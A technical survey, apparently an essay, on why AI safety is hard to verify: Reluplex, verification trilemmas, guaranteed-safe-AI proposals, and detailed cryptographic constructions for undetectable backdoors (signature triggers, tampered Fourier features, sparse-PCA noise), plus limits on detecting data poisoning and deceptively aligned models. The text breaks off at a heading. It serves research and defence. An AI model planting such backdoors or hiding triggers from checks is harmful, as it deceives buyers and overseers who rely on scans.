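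The reply is correct about the mathematics, but its examples come from software that people wrote to be understood. The engineers who verify an operating system know what each part is for, and they can rewrite a part if they cannot prove that it works. Training a neural network adjusts its weights until it performs well, but does not produce an explanation of why it does. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes large networks as incomprehensible to humans, which makes manual reasoning about them impossible. Verifying a particular system still requires somebody to find a proof, and nobody has found one showing that a large language model is safe.

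This is a serious objection to optimism about trained networks, but Rice's theorem adds nothing to it. No one has proved these models safe because the models are opaque and "safe" has no agreed definition, and both would still be true even if the halting problem were decidable. CSER concedes the related point that a system can be predictable in principle and still have consequences nobody foresees.

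### Finite networks and slow verification

A trained network on its own, like the bank's loan classifier, always finishes running and accepts inputs only up to a certain length. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, therefore says Rice's theorem does not apply to language models with finite numerical precision and a fixed context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

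Testing every possible input is even less practical for a language model than for the loan classifier. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill in the bank's 300-box form.

A proof can cover many inputs at once, so a verifier does not have to check them one by one. Katz and colleagues study networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units pass numbers on and which return zero, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can quickly find out whether any input breaks a simple rule. However, n units have up to 2ⁿ such combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind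 of growth in every case.

Their program, Reluplex, still proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLU units each, prototypes for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For example, it proved that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Reluplex starts with a provisional solution in which some units' inputs and outputs do not match, and repairs the mismatches as it goes. It considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to, and for many units it never does.

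If the loan classifier were small enough, the bank could use such a tool to check whether changing the last digits of the requested amount ever turns a refusal into an approval. A proof that this never happens would rule out that kind of trigger for every customer. It would not cover a trigger in the address, which the bank would have to think of separately.

Understanding a network can be as hard as verifying it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case, some even when an approximate answer is enough. They also identify more modest questions that fast algorithms can answer. Some questions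 are hard even for decision trees, which many people regard as easy to interpret. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) proves NP-hardness for a question about accepted cases that stay accepted when any single feature changes. These are worst-case results, and researchers continue to look for methods that work well on the networks they have.

### Memory, tools and systems that always halt

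Developers rarely run a language model only once on a fixed prompt. In an agent, a program calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it chooses and feeds back the results. If the agent can also read and write files, the model can act as the control unit of a Turing machine and the files as its tape. If it can execute code, it can run any program it writes or downloads. Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption is implausible for a network on its own, but it is a fair description of what such an agent can do.

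Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, show how a loop removes the guarantee of halting. A language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit. A real agent has finite memory, so its behaviour remains decidable in principle. But one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so in practice the agent might as well be unbounded.

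Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always halt. More generally, they would start with a few components proven to have a desired property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, without anyone having to check an arbitrary system for it. For example, a network with finitely many layers always halts because each layer takes a fixed amount of work. For an agent, a counter could force a final state after a set number of steps.

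The approach works for halting, but safety is harder to preserve. A component that reads confidential mail and one that sends messages may each be harmless alone but leak secrets together. Melo and colleagues do not provide a set of operations that would prevent this for a general AI system. They also write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true only if the inputs have a fixed maximum length. Without that limit, no algorithm can check all programs like the defective adding program, even though they always halt.

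Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is a filter. A judge function checks each output, and if the output fails, the system returns a stock answer that is known to pass. This constrains the system to outputs that pass the check, and it works without verifying the model itself. The main difficulty, as they acknowledge, is writing a judge function that captures what people want.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

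Agarwal argues that a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Reluplex is sound and complete but can be very slow. Faster tools that calculate cautious bounds on a network's outputs are sound but may fail to certify a safe network. Ordinary testing is fast but can pass an unsafe system.

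The argument is that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and that black-box testing, as in the bank's case, cannot distinguish two systems that differ only on inputs nobody tried.

That second part assumes that the verifier never reads the weights. Agarwal's own example shows why this assumption matters. A classifier answers 1 if its input, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers except between those values, so a tester who never queries that interval cannot tell them apart. But a white-box verifier can read θ directly, and even a black-box tester needs only one query, at 0.05, to settle every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. For verifiers that read weights, the trilemma follows from the hardness result alone, so it adds little to that result.

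Agarwal also tested a bounding tool on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. The tool certified up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive at 64% and above. Agarwal takes the failure to certify the whole region as a measure of the gap that the theory predicts, but there are simpler explanations. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in the region, and the tool's bounds are loose by design. An exact solver like Reluplex, which handled networks with 300 units, could have shown which explanation was right.

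The trilemma is most useful as a guide to reporting safety claims. Agarwal asks anyone who makes one to state which of the three properties they have given up, which inputs and specification the claim covers, and what it does not cover.

### The "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that five independent mathematical results show that AI cannot be both safe and highly capable. One of these, a proof that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, is sound but familiar. Verifying perfect safety means confirming that no bad input exists, so the proof is the counterpart of Katz and colleagues' result on deciding whether there is one.

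Another of the five is that safe networks have "measure zero" among all possible settings of the weights, so choosing weights at random would practically never produce one. In a proof sketch, Yao argues that a small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, and infers that the set of safe networks has no volume. The inference is invalid, and the irrational numbers are a counterexample. Every irrational number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, but a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost certainly irrational. The premise is also doubtful, since a network whose outputs stay well inside the safe range for all permitted inputs remains safe after a small enough change to its weights.

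Yao's experiment also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability under the 1% safety threshold. If safe policies formed a set of measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none. Yao presents the figure as evidence that safe policies are extremely rare, but developers use training to find rare settings rather than choosing weights at random.

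Yao's better argument for taking worst cases seriously is that a capable system with the wrong objective may search for situations in which its safeguards fail, so a low average failure rate offers little reassurance. This is a good reason to want guarantees that cover every input, but it does not show that such guarantees are impossible, because a system that looks for weak points in its environment does not thereby make its own weights hard to verify.

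### Finite domains and self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita disputes Melo and colleagues' claim that finite, halting systems solve the problem. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. A structure can represent a computer's memory and each step of its run. Exhaustive search can check any one structure, but no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations. He argues that a self-modifying AI system needs this guarantee because it might turn into any of those configurations.

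He then considers self-modification directly. Let Φ be a procedure that turns each program into its next version. A safety property persists in a program if the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. Suppose that the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour, that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a further technical condition holds. Then persistence is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the safety property persists.

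Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every program, but it does not rule out a proof about one program and its successors. Gumbau Mezquita therefore goes too far in concluding that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The containment argument goes too far for the same reason. Suppose an agent rewrites its planning software every day but cannot alter a filter that blocks payments above a fixed sum. Its behaviour may keep changing, but the payment limit will still hold for every version. Gumbau Mezquita recognises that such filters offer a way around the theorem, with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. That loss may be small, since the agent gives up only the freedom to change the filter.

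He also argues that a second AI system could not solve the problem by supervising the first. To verify everything a general system might do, the supervisor would have to be equally general, and would then need a supervisor itself. But a supervisor can instead require a proof that each proposed action or modification is safe, and refuse any without one. This is easier than predicting the system's behaviour, because checking a finished proof is a simple mechanical task, however hard the proof was to find. Gumbau Mezquita lists this method, called proof-carrying code, among his containment strategies, and notes that it would block safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

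### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme based on proofs of this kind. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the developers need a proof for only one system and can redesign or discard any system they cannot find a proof for.

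Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice that the collision-avoidance networks give. Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on the sensors, how quickly each aircraft turns and what the other one does. A proof that they stay apart would therefore need a world model, which is a mathematical description of all of these.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this is the programme's weakest point. Proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model connecting its symbols to that world. For many of the most serious threats, such as the misuse of biology, Dickson thinks the world is too complex to model well enough, and that nobody could measure its current state in enough detail, a problem that more powerful theorem provers would not solve.

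The specification is a separate problem. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harm, and how likely harm must be before a machine should avoid an action. A verifier would enforce even a bad answer to these questions. Both objections are strongest for general assistants that act in an open world. They matter much less for a controller with a narrow task, where engineers already have good equations and can state what must never happen.

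In 2026, researchers were still verifying networks on the scale of such controllers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, and cites the 2017 collision-avoidance results as a sign that the technique has potential for real-world networks. Agarwal considers exact verification practical for embedded controllers, small submodules and classifiers with bounded inputs, but lists the best guarantee achievable for current language models as an open question.

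Software is a more promising subject for proof, because programming languages have exact rules and specifications can often be exact too. AI systems can write both the program and the proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a machine-checked proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant. The proof checker verifies the finished program, so it does not matter whether the model that wrote it is opaque or even deceptively aligned, as long as people have written the right specification and the checker is sound.

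## Backdoors that cannot be found by inspecting a model

Verification tools like Reluplex can search a small loan classifier for a particular kind of trigger, but a dishonest firm can give the bank a network on which every realistic search fails. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022 under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their first construction works for any classifier and hides the backdoor from a bank that can only query the model. Their second hides it even from a bank that has all the weights and the training data, but it works for only two simple kinds of network. Later papers cover more kinds of network, usually with extra assumptions or a weaker guarantee.

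### Defining an undetectable backdoor

The formal definition compares the firm's two procedures, Backdoor and Activate, with an honest training method, Train. Train uses labelled examples drawn from a data distribution D to produce a classifier h, which outputs +1 ("approve") or −1 ("refuse"). Backdoor produces a classifier h̃ and the secret key, and Activate uses the key to turn an input x into x′.

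The altered input must meet two conditions, where γ is a fixed limit on the size of the change:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ  and  h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if the distributions of classifiers that Train and Backdoor produce are computationally indistinguishable for every D. It is black-box or white-box undetectable depending on the detector's access to the classifier.

A backdoor is therefore undetectable only relative to a training method. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so a classifier with an undetectable backdoor must be about as accurate as one without a backdoor. For the same reason, triggers must be extremely rare among ordinary applications.

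Goldwasser and colleagues separately define non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing doctored applications gives an observer no noticeable help in doctoring others, even when the observer chooses which applications the firm doctors. The definition compares an observer who has seen such examples with one who has seen none, because a classifier may also have natural weak spots that anyone can exploit.

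### A backdoor that opens with a digital signature

In a simplified version of the black-box construction, the firm picks a secret string of n bits and builds a network that computes an n-bit checksum of each application. If the checksum equals the secret string, one chosen entry of the application determines the network's answer. Otherwise the network behaves like the honest classifier. Anyone who knows the string can make any application's checksum match it by changing at most n entries.

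If the bank picks an application without knowing the string, the application matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 128, that is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A bank that had tested a billion applications per second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding a match. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest thinking of n as a number like 2,048, for which the chance per test is about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹⁷.

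The weakness of this version is that the network contains the secret string, so anyone who can read the weights can find the backdoor and use it. A digital signature scheme removes part of this weakness. It has two keys: a private one for signing messages and a public one for checking signatures. The firm puts only the public key into the network. The network treats an application as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y and a field σ with room for a signature. Its rule is:

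- If σ is a valid signature on (w, y), give the answer that y encodes.
- Otherwise, give the honest classifier's answer h(w, y, σ).

To trigger the backdoor, the firm sets y to the answer it wants, signs (w, y) with its private key and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is now the length of the signature.

To find any input on which the two classifiers differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, meaning produce a valid one without the private key. Secure schemes make forgery infeasible, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable for every training method. It is also non-replicable, because a secure scheme resists forgery even by someone who has seen signatures on many messages of their choice. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is about the weakest assumption that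 cryptographers use.

With white-box access, the bank may recognise the signature-checking part of the network and refuse the model for that reason. But it still cannot produce an application that the model handles wrongly, because that would require forging a signature.

The loan example also makes the attack look easier than it is, because a signature typically takes up several hundred bits, far more than the last digits of a loan amount can hold. Images and long documents have much more room for a signature.

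### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a training method from 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer, in which unit i computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of gᵢ and x and adding the results. The method draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weight wᵢ of each unit, and the network's answer is the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x).

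An honest firm draws the entries of each gᵢ from the normal distribution. The dishonest firm first picks a secret vector s and then draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ always lies very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, and each half-turn reverses the cosine's sign:

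cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + s⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + π(2k + 1)) = −φᵢ(x)

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision flips unless the application was extremely close to the borderline. The firm carries out the rest of the training exactly as promised, so a check that it ran the right algorithm and data would miss the backdoor unless the check also covered the random numbers.

To detect the tampering, the bank would have to notice something unusual about the vectors gᵢ, which we can picture as a cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. Without tampering, the cloud looks round and fuzzy from every side. With tampering, it still looks that way from nearly every side, but its points fall into thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of s. Cryptographers call such distributions "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows s can see the layers immediately, but everyone else has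 to search an enormous number of directions to find them.

The Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) assumption is that no efficient algorithm can detect such layers. Formally, an algorithm receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random normal vector. Either every z is a random number between 0 and 1, or every z is the fractional part of γ⟨y, s⟩ plus a small error, where γ is now a scaling factor and s is a secret vector. The algorithm has to determine which. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that an efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The assumption is unproven, but its failure would also affect post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and relies on the hardness of the same lattice problems.

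To complete the proof, suppose a detector could tell backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. Given a set of vectors of unknown origin, we could use them as the hidden layer, complete the training honestly and run the detector on the network. The result would show whether the vectors are arranged in layers, which we assumed cannot be determined.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept. It leaves one layer of the network random, whereas developers normally train all of them. The backdoor is also easy to replicate, since subtracting an application from its doctored version reveals s. Finally, making the trigger smaller weakens the proof. In a network with d inputs, the trigger can change as few as d^ε of them, for any fixed ε above zero, but the lattice problem behind the proof then has only about d^ε dimensions, and cryptographers generally want several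 hundred. To get 500 dimensions, the network would need 250,000 inputs for ε = ½ and 62.5 billion for ε = ¼.

The second white-box construction covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. It relies on a different problem, sparse PCA, which reappears in later work on larger networks.

### Certifying robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a model's answer. A classifier is robust if it has no adversarial examples, and some training methods aim to produce such classifiers. Suppose one of these methods always succeeds, but someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in the classifiers it produces. Every input to a backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example nearby, yet no efficient test can tell that classifier from a robust one. A program that certified the robust classifiers and rejected the backdoored ones would be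 such a test. Any efficient program for certifying robustness must therefore either certify classifiers that are vulnerable on every input or reject robust ones.

This conclusion applies to every training method when the certifier has black-box access, because the signature construction works with every method, but with white-box access it applies only to methods for which somebody has found a white-box backdoor. If a method always produces networks whose weights have some quickly checkable property that guarantees robustness, no white-box undetectable backdoor can exist for that method, because checking for the property would expose any backdoored imitation. A bank that doesn't trust its supplier could insist on such a method.

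The random Fourier construction is a poor illustration of the problem. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for these networks than the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The keyless method must work about as well on networks without a backdoor, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Networks of this type were therefore not robust to begin with. The undetectability theorem is still correct, but the key gives the firm no power that a competent stranger lacks, and the bank's model is vulnerable even if the firm is honest. The signature construction avoids this flaw because using its backdoor without the key would require forging a signature.

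### Obfuscated networks

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. One might be used to hide the signature check from a bank that can read the weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues noted that the standard formal version, indistinguishability obfuscation, is too weak by itself. The guarantee is that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A clean classifier and a backdoored one give different answers on triggers, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

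Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) found a way around this obstacle in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They showed that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and a technical condition holds, any training method followed by an obfuscation step can be given a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether any backdoor could be both. The result also extends to language models, which needed separate treatment because text has no least significant digits to alter.

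The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated network with an honest obfuscated one. As Bogdanov and colleagues object, honest developers do not deliver obfuscated networks, and known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient for practical use. A bank could refuse any network that its supplier had obfuscated, and the theorem would then not apply.

### Sparse secrets in pre-trained classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study image classifiers of the kind people download from public repositories, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their attack alters only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

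A pre-trained classifier is a single fixed set of weights, so there is no obvious distribution of honest models to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues construct such a distribution by adding Gaussian noise to some of the weights. They prove that if the original classifier decides nearly all inputs by a clear enough margin, small enough noise leaves those decisions unchanged. A fair detector should therefore accept the noisy version as honest. The backdoored version contains the same kind of noise plus a faint signal along a secret direction with only a few nonzero coordinates.

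Telling the two versions apart amounts to the sparse PCA problem. Given a set of random vectors, the detector must determine whether they vary equally in all directions or slightly more along one secret direction v. In symbols, the two possibilities are

N(0, I)  and  N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

where v has only k non-zero entries out of d and θ measures the strength of the signal. Researchers believe that this is hard when k is at most about √d and θ is small enough. Their main reason is a link to the planted clique problem, which is like looking for a small group of mutual friends that someone has hidden in a large random social network.

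The guarantee is weaker than the one from signatures or CLWE. A detector's advantage over guessing tends to zero as the layers get wider, but it need not shrink faster than every fixed power of the width. Existing algorithms for sparse PCA rule out that stronger guarantee.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on nine combinations of architecture and dataset. Three published detectors flagged backdoored models and noisy clean models at rates that differed by only 12 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time on average for each architecture.

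However, the same experiments show that the theorem does not yet protect the attacker at these sizes. The backdoored version of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, classified 78.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 86.8% for both the original and the noisy clean version. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could often have detected the difference by counting errors, which is a simple and efficient test. The backdoor was much harder to detect this way in the vision transformer, whose accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. In either case, a buyer who had the original developer's weights could compare the two files and see that someone had changed them.

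### Backdoors that leave almost no trace

A detector with unlimited computing power could find the secret direction in the Fourier or sparse PCA constructions, but it would mostly miss the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues plant. Their backdoor lets its owner make clearly different inputs produce almost the same output, rather than making similar inputs produce different outputs. A system that compares images by their outputs would count two such inputs as a match.

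The result covers networks that satisfy three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of random normal numbers, which training leaves unchanged. It compresses n numbers to a smaller number m.
2. The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than fixed factors. The ratio between the two factors is the distortion, β.
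3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The second constraint excludes most classifiers, including the bank's, because a network that reduces many numbers to one decision must give the same output for some very different inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore consider networks that produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an input for later comparison.

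The backdoor is a secret vector z, with every entry +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and the later layers cannot magnify the small remaining difference very much. There are 2ⁿ possible vectors of this kind, so an honest random matrix almost certainly has some that it shrinks nearly to nothing. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and doing so would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The dishonest firm avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing a matrix to fit it. Honest networks thus contain the same weakness, and the main difference is that the firm knows where it is.

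The two distributions of matrices differ slightly. The dishonest procedure is twice as likely to produce a matrix with twice as many suitable vectors, because the firm might have started from any of them. Most of the proof shows that the number of suitable vectors varies little between matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

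They also show that a simple test, adding up the squares of all the matrix's entries, nearly reaches this limit. The total tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored network because the matrix has lost nearly all its variation along z. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the average total falls from 1,000,000 to about 999,900, while chance alone moves it by around 1,400 either way. A detector using this total would guess right about 51.4% of the time.

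This falls short of the usual standard for statistical indistinguishability, because √(m/n) does not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. The shortfall matters little to a bank with one model. But a repository that received about 1,300 separately generated models from one firm, all honest or all backdoored, could pool the totals and tell which kind they were with about 90% accuracy.

### How much power the owner gains

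The flaw in the random Fourier construction led Bogdanov and colleagues to measure what a backdoor is worth to its owner. They define its strength as a ratio:

strength = (smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve) ÷ (largest output difference that the owner gets by adding z)

A strength above 1 means that the owner can do something that outsiders cannot. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their theorem guarantees a strength of at least

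2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

For n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 10²⁷/β. In a deep network, the distortion β can be large enough to greatly reduce this figure. With a common setting of the leaky ReLU, an activation function that satisfies the second constraint, each layer can multiply β by 100, so ten layers could multiply it by 10²⁰.

To demonstrate the idea, Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. A linear classifier that used the embeddings labelled about 89% of the test pictures correctly, while purely linear models managed at most 84%. They added a scaled-up copy of the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was.

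The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but the theorem guarantees very little about a network of this size. The first layer compresses 784 numbers to 256, so 2^(n/m) is only about 8 while √(nm) is 448, and the formula gives a strength far below 1, even before distortion. The distance bound is also weak, since √(m/n) is about 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues present the network as a proof of concept and leave the exact distance for future work.

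In a separate test on single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted vector gave an output hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that three search algorithms found. The statistical guarantee does not cover a vector this extreme. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that such backdoors are still computationally undetectable, but they have not proved it.

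### Proving who trained a model

A developer can put the same mathematics to benign use by planting z in its own model and revealing it later to prove ownership. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on an input of all zeros and on z, because the two outputs should be almost identical. Nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes this check, even with all the weights.

Once the developer has published z, other people can present it too. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the developer could prove ownership repeatedly with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that someone knows a secret without revealing it. The test identifies only whoever generated the first layer. If someone copied that layer and trained new layers on top, the original developer could still pass the test, provided that the new layers met the second constraint. That could help a developer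 trace a stolen model, but it doesn't prove that the developer did all of the training.

### Detectors that assume nothing about the attacker

Detection can also be impossible when the attacker uses no cryptography. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can only replace some of the training data, and a detector that has to determine whether this happened. To make the impossibility result as strong as possible, they give the detector the whole training set, exact knowledge of the distribution of clean data, and unlimited computing power. However, the detector has to work against every attacker whose data differ enough from the clean data.

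If there are infinitely many possible data points, the theorem is that no such universal detector can guarantee an error rate below 50%, which is the rate for tossing a coin. If the number of possible data points is finite, let it be K. Let α be the error rate that the detector must achieve, and suppose that the distance between the clean and malicious distributions is at least 1 − b. For large K, the detector then needs a training set of size at least roughly

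N ≈ √(bK ln(1/(2α))).

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose clean data points are drawn uniformly from K possibilities, while the attacker secretly picks a small fraction b of these and draws only from them. As long as no data point appears twice, the two kinds of training set look exactly alike to someone who doesn't know which possibilities the attacker picked. Repeats become likely only when the number of data points, N, approaches √(bK).

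Pichler and colleagues calculate the bound for several datasets, with b = 0.001 and an error rate of 10%. For MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a universal detector would need at least 10⁹⁴² training examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is a few dozen examples. They also prove that detection is always possible when K is small enough compared with the size of the training set.

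The huge figures include every possible arrangement of pixels as a potential data point, although nearly all of these look like static. The theorem's worst case can also include a distribution of clean data that makes detection hard, whereas real handwriting is far more regular. So the figure for MNIST doesn't mean that someone who knows what digits look like would need 10⁹⁴² of them to notice tampering.

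Knowledge of the attacker makes an even bigger difference. If the detector knows both distributions and the attacker has replaced all the data, one example is enough for an error rate of 0.05% at the same value of b. Pichler and colleagues therefore conclude that detectors must make assumptions about the attack or the data, and they state that detection can work in specific scenarios.

An attacker who knows what a detector assumes can sometimes evade it. In a small example, Pichler and colleagues build a detector that projects two-dimensional data onto one direction and tests whether the projected values have the expected distribution. An attacker who knew the direction replaced about half of the 150 training points with malicious ones whose projected values kept the same distribution. This changed the classifier's decisions without triggering the detector. Pichler and colleagues also criticise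 how researchers evaluate detectors, because almost all the studies they reviewed tested only backdoored models and did not report how often the detector raised a false alarm on clean ones.

### Malicious trainers and ordinary training

In each of these results, someone deliberately plants a backdoor, and in the cryptographic constructions that person must also keep a secret. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would build a signature check into a network, and if it did so by accident, nobody would have the private key to use it. Honest networks of the kind that Bogdanov and colleagues study also contain vectors like z, but these vectors are harmless as long as nobody can find them.

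A deceptively aligned model has nobody to supply it with a signature, so its trigger would have to be a natural clue that it is no longer in training. The 2⁻ⁿ calculation does not apply to such a clue, which might be quite common. Whether testers can reproduce it depends on what the model has learned to recognise, which these theorems do not address.

A developer that trains its own model is also in a better position than the bank. In the white-box theorem for Fourier features, the detector can see the random numbers but not choose them. A developer that generates its own need not worry about a dishonest supplier at that step, although an employee or a compromised tool could still interfere.

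The theorems give a buyer who has no reason to trust the supplier good reason not to treat a clean scan as proof of safety. Like Goldwasser and colleagues, Choudhary and colleagues call for more work on mitigation. That makes sense against an attacker who knows the cryptography and has a suitable network in which to hide a backdoor. Scanning is still useful against other attackers, many of whom use cruder methods that leave traces existing detectors can find. The buyer may also get another chance to catch the backdoor when someone submits an input that contains the trigger.

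## Recognising a backdoor when it is triggered

A defender who looks for a backdoor while the model is running can examine the trigger as well as the model. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from ARC, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out how much this helps. A defender with unlimited computing power can usually recognise the trigger if the backdoor changes few enough of the model's answers. But if certain cryptographic tools exist, then for some backdoors, no efficient defender can do better than guess whether an input is the trigger.

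### The backdoor game

An attacker and a defender play a game with classifiers that read n bits and return 0 or 1. All the classifiers come from a fixed class F, such as all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D:

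   P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε  and  f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

4. The referee tosses a fair coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting f wins, and so does rejecting f*.

The defender has white-box access to the function it receives and can draw further inputs from D, but it never gets both functions to compare. Random guessing wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues call a class ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

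Choosing the trigger at random is unrealistic, since a real attacker would choose its own, but without this rule the defender can be helpless. Suppose a form has 20 yes-or-no boxes, all 1,048,576 ways of filling it in are equally likely, and every model in the class approves exactly one of them. An attacker who can choose the trigger picks two filled-in forms at random, a and b. The original model approves only a, the backdoored model approves only b, and the trigger is a.

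These models disagree on just two forms in about a million. In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor from the original and called the result "backdoored". Whether the defender receives the original, or the backdoored model and the trigger, it has a model that approves one random form, and another random form to judge. The two cases are identical apart from a one-in-a-million coincidence, so no amount of computing can separate them.

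The random draw prevents this. Once the attacker has committed to an original that approves only a, the referee will almost certainly draw a different form as the trigger. The backdoored model must approve that form, so it approves nothing else. The defender can reject whenever the model approves the form being checked, and will be wrong about once in a million games.

### How rare the backdoor must be

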